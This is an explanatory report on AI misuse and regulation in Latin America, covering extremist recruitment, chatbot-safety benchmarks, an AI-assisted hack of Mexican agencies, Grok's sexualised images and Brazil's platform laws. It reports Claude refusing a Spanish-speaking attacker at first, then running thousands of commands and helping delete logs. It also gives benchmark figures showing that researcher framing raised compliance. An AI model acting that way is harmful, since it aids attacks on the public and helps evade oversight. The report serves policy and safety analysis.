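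The United Nations human rights office has warned that armed groups in Colombia use TikTok and other services to attract children, many of them Indigenous. Some of these groups are factions of the former FARC guerrillas that rejected or abandoned the 2016 peace agreement. Unlike the Mexican cartels, these factions have a political history, but their videos make a similar appeal, with money, motorcycles and weapons. A reviewer would need to know the insignia of factions that often split and rename themselves, and possibly an Indigenous language.

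### Is there evidence that these groups use AI?

None of the police operations and studies above establishes that a group in Latin America used a chatbot to recruit people or plan an attack. The groups may rarely do so, or investigators may not look for chatbot records or may not publish them. Recruiters may have little need for AI, since a short job advertisement with a few emojis takes a minute to write.

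More cases of AI use have been documented outside Latin America. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Canadian police allege that a Montreal teenager used AI, possibly to plan a school attack, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in the Netherlands.

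Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, has counted more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. An attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed as many people without it, so the death toll is not a measure of the harm AI added.

In a June 2026 analysis for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which DW cites, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of the US company Moonshot reported that extremists discuss AI in dedicated Telegram channels, exchange prompts and share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Their examples are supporters of Islamic State and right-wing groups. Brazilian neo-Nazis may have adopted the practice too, since they also use Telegram and follow some of the same international networks, but this is an inference.

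Warnings are the weakest evidence that criminal groups use AI, because describing what a cartel could do with AI does not show that a cartel has done it. *El peligro oculto de la inteligencia artificial en la seguridad de Latinoamérica* (Peirano, 2026) covers one example, a report on AI and security in Latin America and the Caribbean that the Sherman Kent Foundation presented in July 2026. Such reports can still help governments prepare.

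Experts also disagree about how much difference AI makes. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that attackers can find much of the same information elsewhere and that AI is unlikely to make attacks more successful, though he expects more attacks to involve it. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, argues that chatbots save time and effort, and that a coach who answers questions is more useful than a manual. Hadley's argument probably applies best to isolated teenagers, since a cartel can already pay chemists and former soldiers.

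### What the "one-third" study counted

In July 2026, DW reported that about one-third of AI chatbots might help extremists plan attacks, but the figure refers to a third of the chatbots' answers. It comes from Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), which announces a new benchmark. The Chilean newspaper El Mostrador republished the DW story in Spanish as *¿Y si Al Qaeda usa la IA para organizar ataques terroristas?* (2026) and repeated the claim about chatbots in its summary.

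Most models in the study refused some requests and helped with others. If a third of the chatbots had helped and the rest had refused, a user could have avoided the problem by choosing one that refused.

In *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), the team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them, and graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Each model gave about 90 answers, or three to four for each kind of misuse tested. The team used no jailbreaks or follow-up messages. Across the prompts, the user declared a harmful intention, stated no intention, or claimed to be a researcher.

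An answer counted as "usable uplift" if it gave real help beyond what a competent person could find by searching the web in about the same time. This standard is stricter than in many tests of harmful requests, where any harmful content counts.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| All answers that gave usable uplift | about a third (32% according to DW) |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Answers that began with a refusal or warning and then helped | 15% |
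| Compliance when the user declared a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |

About one answer in ten was therefore neither a full refusal nor useful. In a like-for-like comparison, the rate rose from 17% to 42% when the researchers reframed the question. DW understated this effect by comparing 42% with 32%, which is the average for all the prompts.

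The average also depends on which models the team chose. Only four of the 27 were closed models, and another two were open-weight models whose safety training other people had deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts and all their compliant answers were usable, the rate for the other 25 models would be about 27%. The rate for a leading commercial chatbot may be much lower, since Anthropic's Claude was one of the two safest models, or higher, since two Mistral models were among the four worst.

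The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about obtaining firearms. Cartels use firearms more routinely than explosives, so safeguards designed around terrorist bombings may be weaker against the requests Latin American criminals are more likely to make.

The team tested the models only in English, as its announcement states, and Hadley says that future versions will compare languages. The results may not hold in Spanish or Portuguese, and even the ranking of models may differ, as it did when Ford and colleagues tested Mexican Spanish. Language probably matters less for models without safety training, since the Llama models with their refusals removed complied with most harmful prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

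Tech Against Terrorism funded the study itself and offers to work with developers on testing, so it has some interest in showing a need for its expertise. In its announcement, it calls the results a conservative minimum. That is fair for users who keep trying after a refusal, but it may not hold for the average across models, which could be lower if different models were tested.

An October update does count models, and three in five of more than 130 failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Under that rule, a model could refuse 499 of 500 requests and still fail. The standard is defensible for mass-casualty attacks, where one answer may be enough, but the models that failed do not necessarily help most of the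 time.

Other tests also found the problem, but at very different rates. In March 2026, testers posing as people planning violence, including school attacks, questioned ten chatbots. Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses and Perplexity in all of them, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. One of the report's examples of unsafe behaviour was ChatGPT offering campus maps, which are easy to find online and might not have counted as uplift in Hadley's test. In November, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite initial refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

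### Should criminal groups count as terrorists?

Platforms and AI developers already have rules against terrorist content, so it would be convenient to apply them to cartels. Critics object that this lumps together groups with different motives and gives governments dangerous powers.

The United States designated six Mexican cartels and the gangs MS-13 and Tren de Aragua as foreign terrorist organisations in February 2025. In May 2026, it announced the same designation for Brazil's two most powerful criminal organisations, Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) and Comando Vermelho, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Designates Brazilian Criminal Organizations as Foreign Terrorist Organizations*.

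Brazil's 2016 anti-terrorism law requires a motive of xenophobia or of prejudice based on race, colour, ethnicity or religion. A neo-Nazi bomb plot can meet that definition, but drug trafficking for profit does not. Brazil's government has opposed the US terrorist label for the PCC and Comando Vermelho on this ground.

Prevention depends partly on why people join. Someone who joins a neo-Nazi group usually accepts at least part of its ideology, so a former member may be able to argue him out of it. Such arguments don't help a young man who answered an advertisement for a security guard and cannot leave. Aguayo and Arroyo Beristain argue that Mexico will win young people back by offering life projects that compete with what the criminals offer, rather than through bullets or prohibitions.

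Supporters of the terrorist label can reply that victims suffer the same terror whatever the motive. Cartels have murdered political candidates and forced whole villages to flee. Designating a group as terrorist also makes it a US crime to knowingly give it material support, so platforms have a strong incentive to remove its recruiters.

That incentive can also make companies too cautious. Latham & Watkins advise all companies with a connection to Brazil to update their risk assessments, screening and training. A platform that wants to avoid any legal risk might remove posts by journalists, musicians, or people who live in a neighbourhood Comando Vermelho controls and can hardly avoid mentioning it.

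El Salvador's Supreme Court classified the main gangs as terrorist groups in 2015, and since March 2022 the government has detained more than 80,000 people under a state of emergency. Killings have fallen dramatically and many Salvadorans support the policy, but human rights organisations have documented arrests of people with no gang connections. In April 2022, the legislature also made reproducing gang messages in the media punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A moderation system based on that law would treat a news report that quotes a gang message much like a recruitment video.

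The objection is a convincing argument against giving states or companies unlimited discretion, but it does not mean platforms must tolerate cartel recruitment. They can ban conduct such as recruiting children, deceiving people into forced labour or selling weapons without deciding whether the group behind it is terrorist. A chatbot can refuse to write a fake job advertisement on the same basis, although it would still need enough local knowledge to recognise that the job is fake.

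## What do documented cases of AI misuse in the region show?

In the region's best-documented case of AI misuse, an unknown hacker writing in Spanish used Claude to break into Mexican government networks between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude refused at first but later complied, and outside researchers exposed the campaign. Neither this case nor the cases of fraud, sexualised images and election deception show that a safeguard failed because the language was Spanish or Portuguese. Most of the weaknesses involved would probably have mattered in English too.

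### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found records of the attack, including long conversations with Claude, while searching for traces that hackers had left online. It published its first findings on 25 February 2026. The attacker took 150 gigabytes of government data, according to the Bloomberg story in ThePrint's *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter data* (2026). The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records, civil registry files and officials' login details.

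The 195 million records outnumber Mexico's inhabitants, of whom there are about 130 million. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the records cover both individuals and entities. Some may also be duplicates or belong to people who have died. If the 150 gigabytes held nothing else, each record would take up an average of less than 800 bytes, which is enough for a name, a tax number and an address, but not for a scanned document.

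Some of the institutions that Gambit named disputed its findings:

| Institution | Response |
|---|---|
| SAT, the federal tax authority | Reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach |
| INE, the national electoral institute | Had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months |
| State government of Jalisco | Denied a breach and said only federal networks were affected |
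| Monterrey's water utility | Detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
| State governments of Mexico, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, and Mexico City's civil registry | Did not respond |

(The first version of the Bloomberg story, which Claims Journal republished, came out before the SAT and the water utility had replied.)

The water utility's denial does not contradict Gambit. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, helped Gambit with this part of the investigation. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* dates the break-in at the utility to January 2026, just after the period the denial covers. The SAT's clean logs are also weak evidence, because the attacker had asked Claude to delete logs. Valverde reports that by early March, Mexico's anticorruption ministry had opened several investigations, partly to establish whether outsiders had broken in or staff had misused their credentials.

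Two other incidents are easy to confuse with the Claude case. In December 2025, the SAT denied a breach of its invoicing app after reports that someone was selling 120,000 tax receipts, according to Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025). In late January 2026, a group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican institutions, including the SAT, according to *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026). Stolen tax data offered for sale may therefore not have come from the Claude case.

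#### Nine agencies or ten?

Published accounts disagree about the length of the campaign and the number of victims. Bloomberg's story named eight bodies and said the activity lasted roughly a month. A few days later, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) put the total at ten government agencies and a financial institution. Gambit released its full report on 10 April, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit's report counts nine government organisations and dates the campaign from late December to mid-February.

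The April figures are better because Gambit had more time to analyse the material. Dragos reports that Gambit recovered it only in late February, so the first figures came out within days. It is unclear why the number of agencies fell from ten to nine.

Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to seek attention. Dragos's analysis of more than 350 files from the attack, most of them scripts written by AI, provides some support for those findings. But Gambit had recovered the files, so both companies relied on the same evidence.

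Dragos also sells security services, but its conclusions are fairly restrained. It found that the attacker used well-known techniques and that AI mainly made the work faster. Claude identified a server that connected the utility's office network to its industrial systems and tried unsuccessfully to guess the password. Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the systems that control the water supply.

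### Which safeguards failed?

Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent. When the attacker asked it to hide their activity, it replied that "instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags". It later complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

Claude had therefore detected the danger before it helped. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in low-resource languages, where models often detected harm internally but did not refuse. The comparison is loose because Spanish is a high-resource language and nobody has published measurements of Claude's internal activity during this attack. A single-message test that stopped at Claude's first refusals would have given it a good score and missed the help it gave later.

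Account monitoring also seems to have failed. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. That order suggests the company acted on a tip, although its own systems may have flagged something earlier. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026) reports that researchers discovered the breach only after they recovered material from servers the attacker controlled, so if the bans followed Gambit's tip, they came after the attacker had taken the data.

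The attacker also used OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that it had identified the attempts itself and banned the accounts, and that its tools had refused to comply. Gambit says that ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. According to Dragos, GPT models also processed the collected data and produced structured text in Spanish. A system that refuses every open request for hacking could still help a hacker in this way, because a request to organise a table of names looks like office work unless the context shows that the table was stolen.

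The agencies' own defences were the last protection against the attack, and Gambit found evidence that the attacker exploited at least 20 specific vulnerabilities in them. Fixing these would have helped whichever chatbot or language the attacker used.

Anthropic says it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6 includes probes that can disrupt misuse. Such probes examine a model's internal representations instead of its words. Wang and colleagues found that models represent refusal in nearly the same way in Spanish as in English, so the probes might also work well in Spanish. Confirming this would require error rates for each language.

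### Did Spanish make a difference?

The attacker's use of Spanish does not show that Spanish caused the failure. A Spanish speaker attacking Mexican agencies will probably write in Spanish, whether or not Claude is easier to mislead in that language. The case would look the same if Claude were equally safe in English and Spanish, or even somewhat safer in Spanish.

To learn whether the language affected Claude's compliance, researchers would have to send matched English and Spanish versions of the conversation to the same version of Claude many times and compare how often it complied. Nobody has published such a comparison. Controlled tests of other jailbreaks do not answer the question, because Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them less well in Spanish than in English, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well in both.

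Language may not have been decisive. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 targets around the world, so this kind of failure is not limited to Spanish speakers. Much of the work in Mexico also consisted of code, which is largely the same whatever language the user writes in. For example, Claude wrote one 17,000-line script and gave it an English name.

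There is also no sign of a gap in local knowledge. Claude gave its first warning during a conversation about the Mexican government, and a request to delete logs is suspicious in any country.

### Fraud

The person who broke into the Mexican networks also used Claude to prepare for fraud. *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026) describes a script that filled false tax certificates with real data from the SAT. The attacker could not forge the digital seal, so anyone who checked the seal would have detected the fake, but a landlord or a small supplier might only glance at the document. Gambit does not know what, if anything, the attacker did with the stolen identities, and no one is publicly known to have been defrauded with the certificates.

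In October 2026, the security firm Straiker reported that a group called CyberCartel had used Claude, Grok and the Chinese model Kimi against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). Straiker said it had found a database with 4,493 records, including passwords and access keys, and signs that the group was connected to Mexico.

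Spanish-language coverage varies in how certain it sounds. El Punto Crítico mostly uses the conditional, the usual way for Spanish newspapers to mark an unproven allegation, and describes the targets as banks, payment providers and other financial companies. The headline of Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026) states the group's use of AI as a fact, and the summary beneath it describes the targets only as "more than 400 banks". Because that figure counts targets, it does not show how many companies the group broke into.

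If Straiker is right, CyberCartel combined models from three developers, and a ban by one would have left it with the other two. Moonshot also publishes open-weight versions of Kimi, which the group could have run without an account. Better Spanish safety training for Claude would not solve either problem.

Criminals have also used AI in attacks that reached beyond Latin America. One who worked with the ransomware group The Gentlemen connected an AI assistant to the systems he had broken into, so that it could act within them. The campaign reached Mexico and more than two dozen organisations in six countries, according to El Economista's *Ciberdelincuentes usan IA para atacar con ransomware a una organización mexicana* (2026). Because the victims were in so many places, a weakness specific to Spanish is unlikely to explain the campaign.

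These are all cases of hacking, but most people are more likely to encounter a fake advertisement. In October 2025, Brazilian police announced four arrests over Instagram advertisements that used deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of the model Gisele Bündchen and other celebrities to promote non-existent products and giveaways. Investigators traced more than 20 million reais (nearly $4 million) in suspicious funds. Many victims had lost small sums and never went to the police, which gave the swindlers some protection.

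In the Bündchen case, the clearest failure was in Instagram's review of advertisements. Poor Portuguese filters may have contributed, but scammers also use celebrity deepfakes in English, and software could detect a copied face in a video in any language. The police account does not identify the tool used to make the videos, so we can't tell whether its developer had any safeguards.

Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that criminals targeting Latin America and the Caribbean in 2025 still relied mainly on traditional methods: phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), other deception, malware and ransomware. Chatbots may have written many of the phishing messages, but readers cannot tell from a well-written message whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

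### Sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly. After a musician in Rio de Janeiro shared a picture of herself with her cat, she found that strangers were asking Grok to undress her.

In January 2026, Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and consumer protection secretariat jointly recommended that X stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. X announced that month that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

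This was a failure of the model's safeguards and of the product's design, because Grok both made the images and published them. The safeguards were weak even in English, where users obtained the images with simple requests, so the failure was not obviously a language gap.

After the fix, protection may have differed by language and country. A block that recognises a request in English could miss Brazilian slang for the same thing, and only a test comparing equivalent requests in both languages would reveal this. Removing images that are already online depends partly on moderators, and X has very few who know Portuguese. A rule that applies only where the images are illegal could also give women in neighbouring countries different protection from the same company, even if they both write in Spanish.

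### Elections

Evidence from the region's 2026 elections is mostly general. In *De Colombia a Brasil*, Ríos Tobar (2026) argues that AI has helped spread mass disinformation, which has fed claims of electoral fraud, but she considers the catastrophic forecasts of two years earlier too alarmist. She cites a German Marshall Fund report that found significant deepfake campaigns in 39% of the elections it had monitored in 30 countries since late 2023. This figure does not measure how many voters saw a deepfake or changed their minds.

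A search for incidents in the 2026 Colombian and Brazilian elections found no case where it was known who made the content, what tool they used and how the platform responded. Without all three details, nobody can tell which safeguard failed, because a campaign could make a deceptive video with an open-weight model, a commercial service whose filter missed the request, or ordinary editing software.

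On the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in May 2025, fake videos on X showed former Argentine president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party had withdrawn its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato. She was still running, and the city's electoral court ordered X to remove the videos.

Local knowledge probably mattered, because nothing in the videos was violent, obscene or insulting. To see the harm, a reviewer had to know who Lospennato was and that the vote was the next day. A fluent Spanish speaker in Madrid might have watched the announcement and found nothing wrong with it. It is less clear that X's moderators failed because they lacked local knowledge, since they may never have reviewed the videos before the court acted.

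### What the developers report

AI companies publish reports on some of the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) highlights a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign and attempts by Chinese companies to copy Claude's abilities.

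The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved its more capable Fable or Mythos models, and it concerned copying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report therefore offers little evidence of how well the newest models resist being used for fraud or hacking in any language. They may be better protected, or criminals may have had less time to use them.

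An earlier report from Anthropic (2025) covers a romance scam bot, an online store for stolen card details and services that create false identities. Any of these could be used against people in Latin America. The report's case titles give the type of crime but not the language of the operators or victims.

In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write long Spanish-language articles criticising the United States. News outlets in several Latin American countries published the articles, some as sponsored content.

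AI let the foreign operators reach Latin American readers in fluent Spanish without hiring Latin American writers. They did not need safeguards to be weaker in Spanish, because asking for an article that criticises a government is legitimate in any language. OpenAI had to detect the operation from the accounts' behaviour, and the newspapers could have stopped it by checking who was paying.

Google and Microsoft also publish threat reports, which focus on hackers linked to the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That is a reasonable priority for companies with government customers, but it means the reports are unlikely to cover a scammer in Lima who uses a chatbot to write to pensioners.

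### Why the cases cannot be counted

The number of published cases depends on how much misuse occurs, how much of it is detected, and how much of that is disclosed. Differences in detection can therefore distort comparisons between languages. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people misuse a chatbot in English and 200 in Spanish, and the developer detects 20% of the English cases but only 10% of the Spanish ones. It then knows of 200 English cases and 20 Spanish ones. If it publishes ten typical cases, about one will be in Spanish, although one in six misusers wrote in Spanish. The weaker safeguard in Spanish would make Spanish misuse look less common than it is.

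Developers do not choose typical cases to publish, either. Anthropic says its 2025 report covers "several recent examples" and that its team looks for sophisticated misuse. Unskilled fraudsters who fail may be far more common but never appear in such reports.

Anthropic finds misuse cases through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Any of these could work less well in Spanish or Portuguese. Better detection would increase the number of published cases, so a rise in Spanish-language cases could mean that safeguards are improving.

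How a case comes to light also affects how well outsiders can verify it. When Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, the only source was its own monitoring, and it did not publish the technical traces that other researchers need to verify an attack. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) recounts that some researchers disputed the account. The Mexican breach left files that outsiders could examine, but Gambit found them because the attacker had left them exposed. A more careful attacker might not have been discovered.

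Public incident databases have the same problems. The AI Incident Database's *Mexican voters* page lists the breach of nine agencies as one incident, number 1430, based on two reports, so it adds no more to the total than a single fake advertisement might. AI software generated the OECD's entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data*, from press reports. The entry treats the theft as established despite the authorities' denial, and gives the shorter period from the first news stories. A count of such entries mostly measures what journalists have covered, and few journalists cover small individual losses, such as a pensioner in Lima losing fifty dollars.

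Developers could make the evidence more useful by publishing how many accounts they ban for each kind of misuse, the main language of those accounts, and how long each was active before it was banned. These figures would still omit misuse that developers didn't detect. But if accounts used for the same kind of fraud lasted three days in English and three weeks in Spanish, that would be a strong sign of an enforcement gap.

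## What can Latin American law require of platforms and AI developers?

Brazil has the most detailed rules in the region. They let victims claim damages from a platform that ignored a complaint, require companies to keep a representative in the country, and make AI services block requests for intimate images of other people. They do not set a standard for protection in Portuguese or make developers publish how long abusive accounts last in each language, but a company whose staff and software handle Portuguese poorly will struggle to comply. Mexico, Colombia, Chile, Argentina and Peru have narrower laws, which mostly punish the person who misuses AI or let a judge order content removed.

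| Brazilian rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply | Main penalty | Does it reach chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court ruling on platform liability | In force, final since June 2026 | Services that carry other people's content | Damages | Mostly not |
| Decree 12.975 | In force since 20 July 2026 | Internet services, above all those that carry users' posts | Fines of up to 10% of Brazilian revenue, suspension | In part |
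| Decree 12.976, on violence against women | In force since 20 July 2026 | Platforms and AI services | The same | Yes, for intimate images |
| Child-protection law 15.211/2025 | In force since 17 March 2026 | Any digital service that minors are likely to use | Fines of up to 50 million reais per violation, suspension | Yes |
| Electoral AI rules | In force for the 2026 elections | Candidates, parties, platforms | Removal of content, loss of office | Mainly covers publication |
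| AI bill 2338/2023 | Proposal | Developers and users of AI systems | Fines of up to 50 million reais per violation | Yes |

### Liability for users' posts

Under Article 19 of Brazil's main Internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025, the Supreme Court (STF) ruled by eight votes to three that this rule was partly unconstitutional, according to the court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. It settled the remaining appeals on 17 June 2026, in a final ruling reported in Agência Brasil's *Brazil* (2026).

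Justice Dias Toffoli, in *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, set out the revised wording, which treats content in four ways:

- For most crimes and other unlawful acts, a platform that leaves a post up after a complaint shares liability with its author. It escapes if it analysed the post carefully and can show reasonable doubt that it was unlawful.
- For defamation and similar offences, the platform is still liable only if it disobeys a court order.
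- For paid advertisements and artificial distribution networks, such as groups of fake accounts, courts presume that the platform is at fault even if nobody complained. It can rebut this by showing that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
- For seven groups of serious crimes, the platform must remove content immediately. They include terrorism, incitement to discrimination, encouragement of self-harm, sexual crimes against children and human trafficking. A single missed post is not enough for liability under this rule, which requires a "systemic failure".

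These categories cover the region's known forms of misuse unevenly. A profile that glorifies Nazism may count as incitement to discrimination, and a fake job offer that leads to forced labour may count as human trafficking, so a platform should look for both without waiting for complaints. Fraud is not on the list, although the rule on advertisements applies if a scammer pays Instagram to promote a celebrity deepfake. If he shares the same video in an unpaid post to a neighbourhood group, the platform is normally liable only after somebody complains. Private messages, email and closed video meetings keep the old protection.

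To avoid a systemic failure, a platform must provide the highest level of security that current technology allows for its type of service. A victim could argue that a company whose filters work well in English but badly in Portuguese has not met that standard. The company might reply that its Portuguese filters are as good as any other company's. The ruling does not establish which comparison applies, and the regulator has yet to define systemic failure. A draft agenda for 2027 and 2028 from ANPD, the National Data Protection Agency, includes rules on the scope of the duty of care, systemic failure and reasonable doubt.

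The ruling concerns third-party content, so it does not clearly cover a chatbot's answer to a private question. If the user posts that answer on Facebook, Facebook may become liable for it, while the developer's liability depends on other laws.

### The two decrees

Brazil's Congress passed rules on children but no general platform law, so the government used decrees to put the ruling into practice, as Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Moves to Increase Citizens’ Security Online* explains. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) also saw a need for new rules, arguing in its *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* that the ruling had left a legal gap.

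Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), the text in the official gazette, requires a company to:

- keep a representative in Brazil who can answer to courts, provide information about moderation and pay fines
- run a permanent complaint channel, confirm each complaint and give reasons for its decision
- identify, assess and manage systemic risks
- keep records of paid advertisements for a year
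- publish annual reports on complaints, advertisements and paid promotion

A representative makes it harder for a company to claim it missed a court's emails, as Telegram did in 2022. The duty to give reasons could expose poor Portuguese moderation, because a user can see whether the explanation fits the post. The decree does not mention the number of moderators, their languages or their error rates. But it does require platforms to give the authorities the data needed to check their safeguards, so ANPD could probably request Portuguese error rates without a new law.

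The second decree, Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), forbids Internet services from using AI to generate or alter intimate content of another person, and orders AI services to identify and block requests for it. A filter that missed such requests in Brazilian slang would not meet this duty. But the duty is proportional to a service's traffic and risk, and ANPD still has to set the details. The decree also does little about open-weight image models that people run at home.

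Once a victim complains, a platform has two hours to take down intimate content and block new uploads of it. For other violence against women online, it has six hours to remove manifestly illegal content or explain why it is keeping it, and 24 hours in less obvious cases. A company with few Portuguese-speaking moderators may struggle to assess a threat written in slang within six hours.

#### Enforcement so far

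In August 2026, ANPD began monitoring 22 services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta AI, and gave each company ten business days to respond, according to MLex's *Brazil’s ANPD begins monitoring digital platforms, AI tools, app stores* (2026). MLex describes the monitoring as a check on the child-protection law, but the agency's plans are broader. ANPD (2026) planned to check social platforms against that law and both decrees. For AI services and app stores, ANPD (2026) planned to focus on intimate images and aimed to cover apps accounting for at least 95% of the relevant downloads in Brazil.

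Companies had to reply in Portuguese, and their replies are public unless they obtain an exemption. The replies could give outsiders their first detailed account of how AI developers protect Brazilian users, but ANPD asked for yes-or-no answers where possible, with a short justification. A developer could truthfully reply that it blocks requests for intimate images without revealing how many it misses in Portuguese. ANPD planned to finish both reviews by November 2026, after which it could refer companies for sanctions.

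The agency has already acted against large companies. *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026) reports that the agency suspended live streams on Discord. ANPD (2026) announced a fine of 153.7 million reais against TikTok for failing to protect children's and adolescents' data. That fine is based on the older data-protection law, so it shows that the agency will punish a large platform, but not that the new decrees work.

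Since 5 October, people have also been able to report platforms to ANPD, for example for having no representative or for failing to detect sexual deepfakes. *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais* (Macia, 2026) explains that the agency analyses most reports in bulk to find patterns and does not reply to the people who sent them. This makes the channel more useful for finding enforcement gaps than for helping a victim who needs one image taken down.

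The decrees may not survive in their present form. In July 2026, an association called ABLE asked a court to suspend them, arguing that the government had not studied their impact and that the decrees could drive out small platforms (Machado da Costa (2026), in *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação*). The decree on platform duties does allow ANPD to set lighter requirements for small companies. Companies may also challenge fines for failures such as a missing complaint channel, because the decree relies partly on penalties in the Marco Civil that Congress wrote for breaches of data and record-keeping rules.

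### Protection of children

The Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, or ECA Digital, has the widest reach of the Brazilian laws. It applies to any technology product or service that minors in Brazil are likely to use, wherever the company is based (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025*, 2025). A general chatbot that teenagers use for homework fits that description even if its developer did not build it for them.

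Companies must choose the most protective privacy settings by default, as Demarest's *Cartilha ECA Digital* (2026) explains. Social networks must link the accounts of under-16s to a parent or guardian. Companies must also remove content that violates children's rights when the victim or certain others complain, without waiting for a court order. These duties could help against networks that coerce minors, though less in closed groups where nobody complains.

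Enforcement has partly focused on age checks. In June 2026, ANPD examined how Apple, Google and Microsoft pass age information through their app stores and operating systems, according to TeleSíntese's *ECA Digital* (2026). A service that knows a user's age can apply stricter safeguards, but those safeguards still have to work on the Portuguese that Brazilian teenagers write.

The law also contains Brazil's closest equivalent to European transparency reporting. Services with more than a million registered minors in Brazil must publish a report in Portuguese every six months. It must include the number of complaints, the amount of moderation by type, and the methods and results of their risk assessments. The language requirement covers only the report, so a company could comply with it even if its moderators barely read Portuguese.

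### Elections

On 2 March, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved its AI rules for the October 2026 elections. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) describes them as rules for candidates and parties. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or promote new AI content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure (O Popular, *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial*, 2026). Campaigns must also disclose their use of AI, and a minister of the court warned that politicians could lose office over abuses (TSE, *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais*, 2026).

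Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) requires platforms to remove prohibited content on their own initiative or when a court orders it. Platforms that sell political promotion must also give advertisers a field to declare AI use. These rules apply when someone publishes content, not when a chatbot or image model generates it.

To comply without a court order, a platform needs to know who the candidates are. More than 28,000 people ran in Brazil's 2022 general elections, most of them for seats in state assemblies or Congress. Software may easily recognise a fake video of the president but miss one of a candidate for the assembly of Acre, a small Amazonian state. The short ban makes compliance somewhat easier, because a reviewer only has to decide whether the video is new, was made with AI and shows a candidate or public figure, not whether it is misleading.

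### The AI bill

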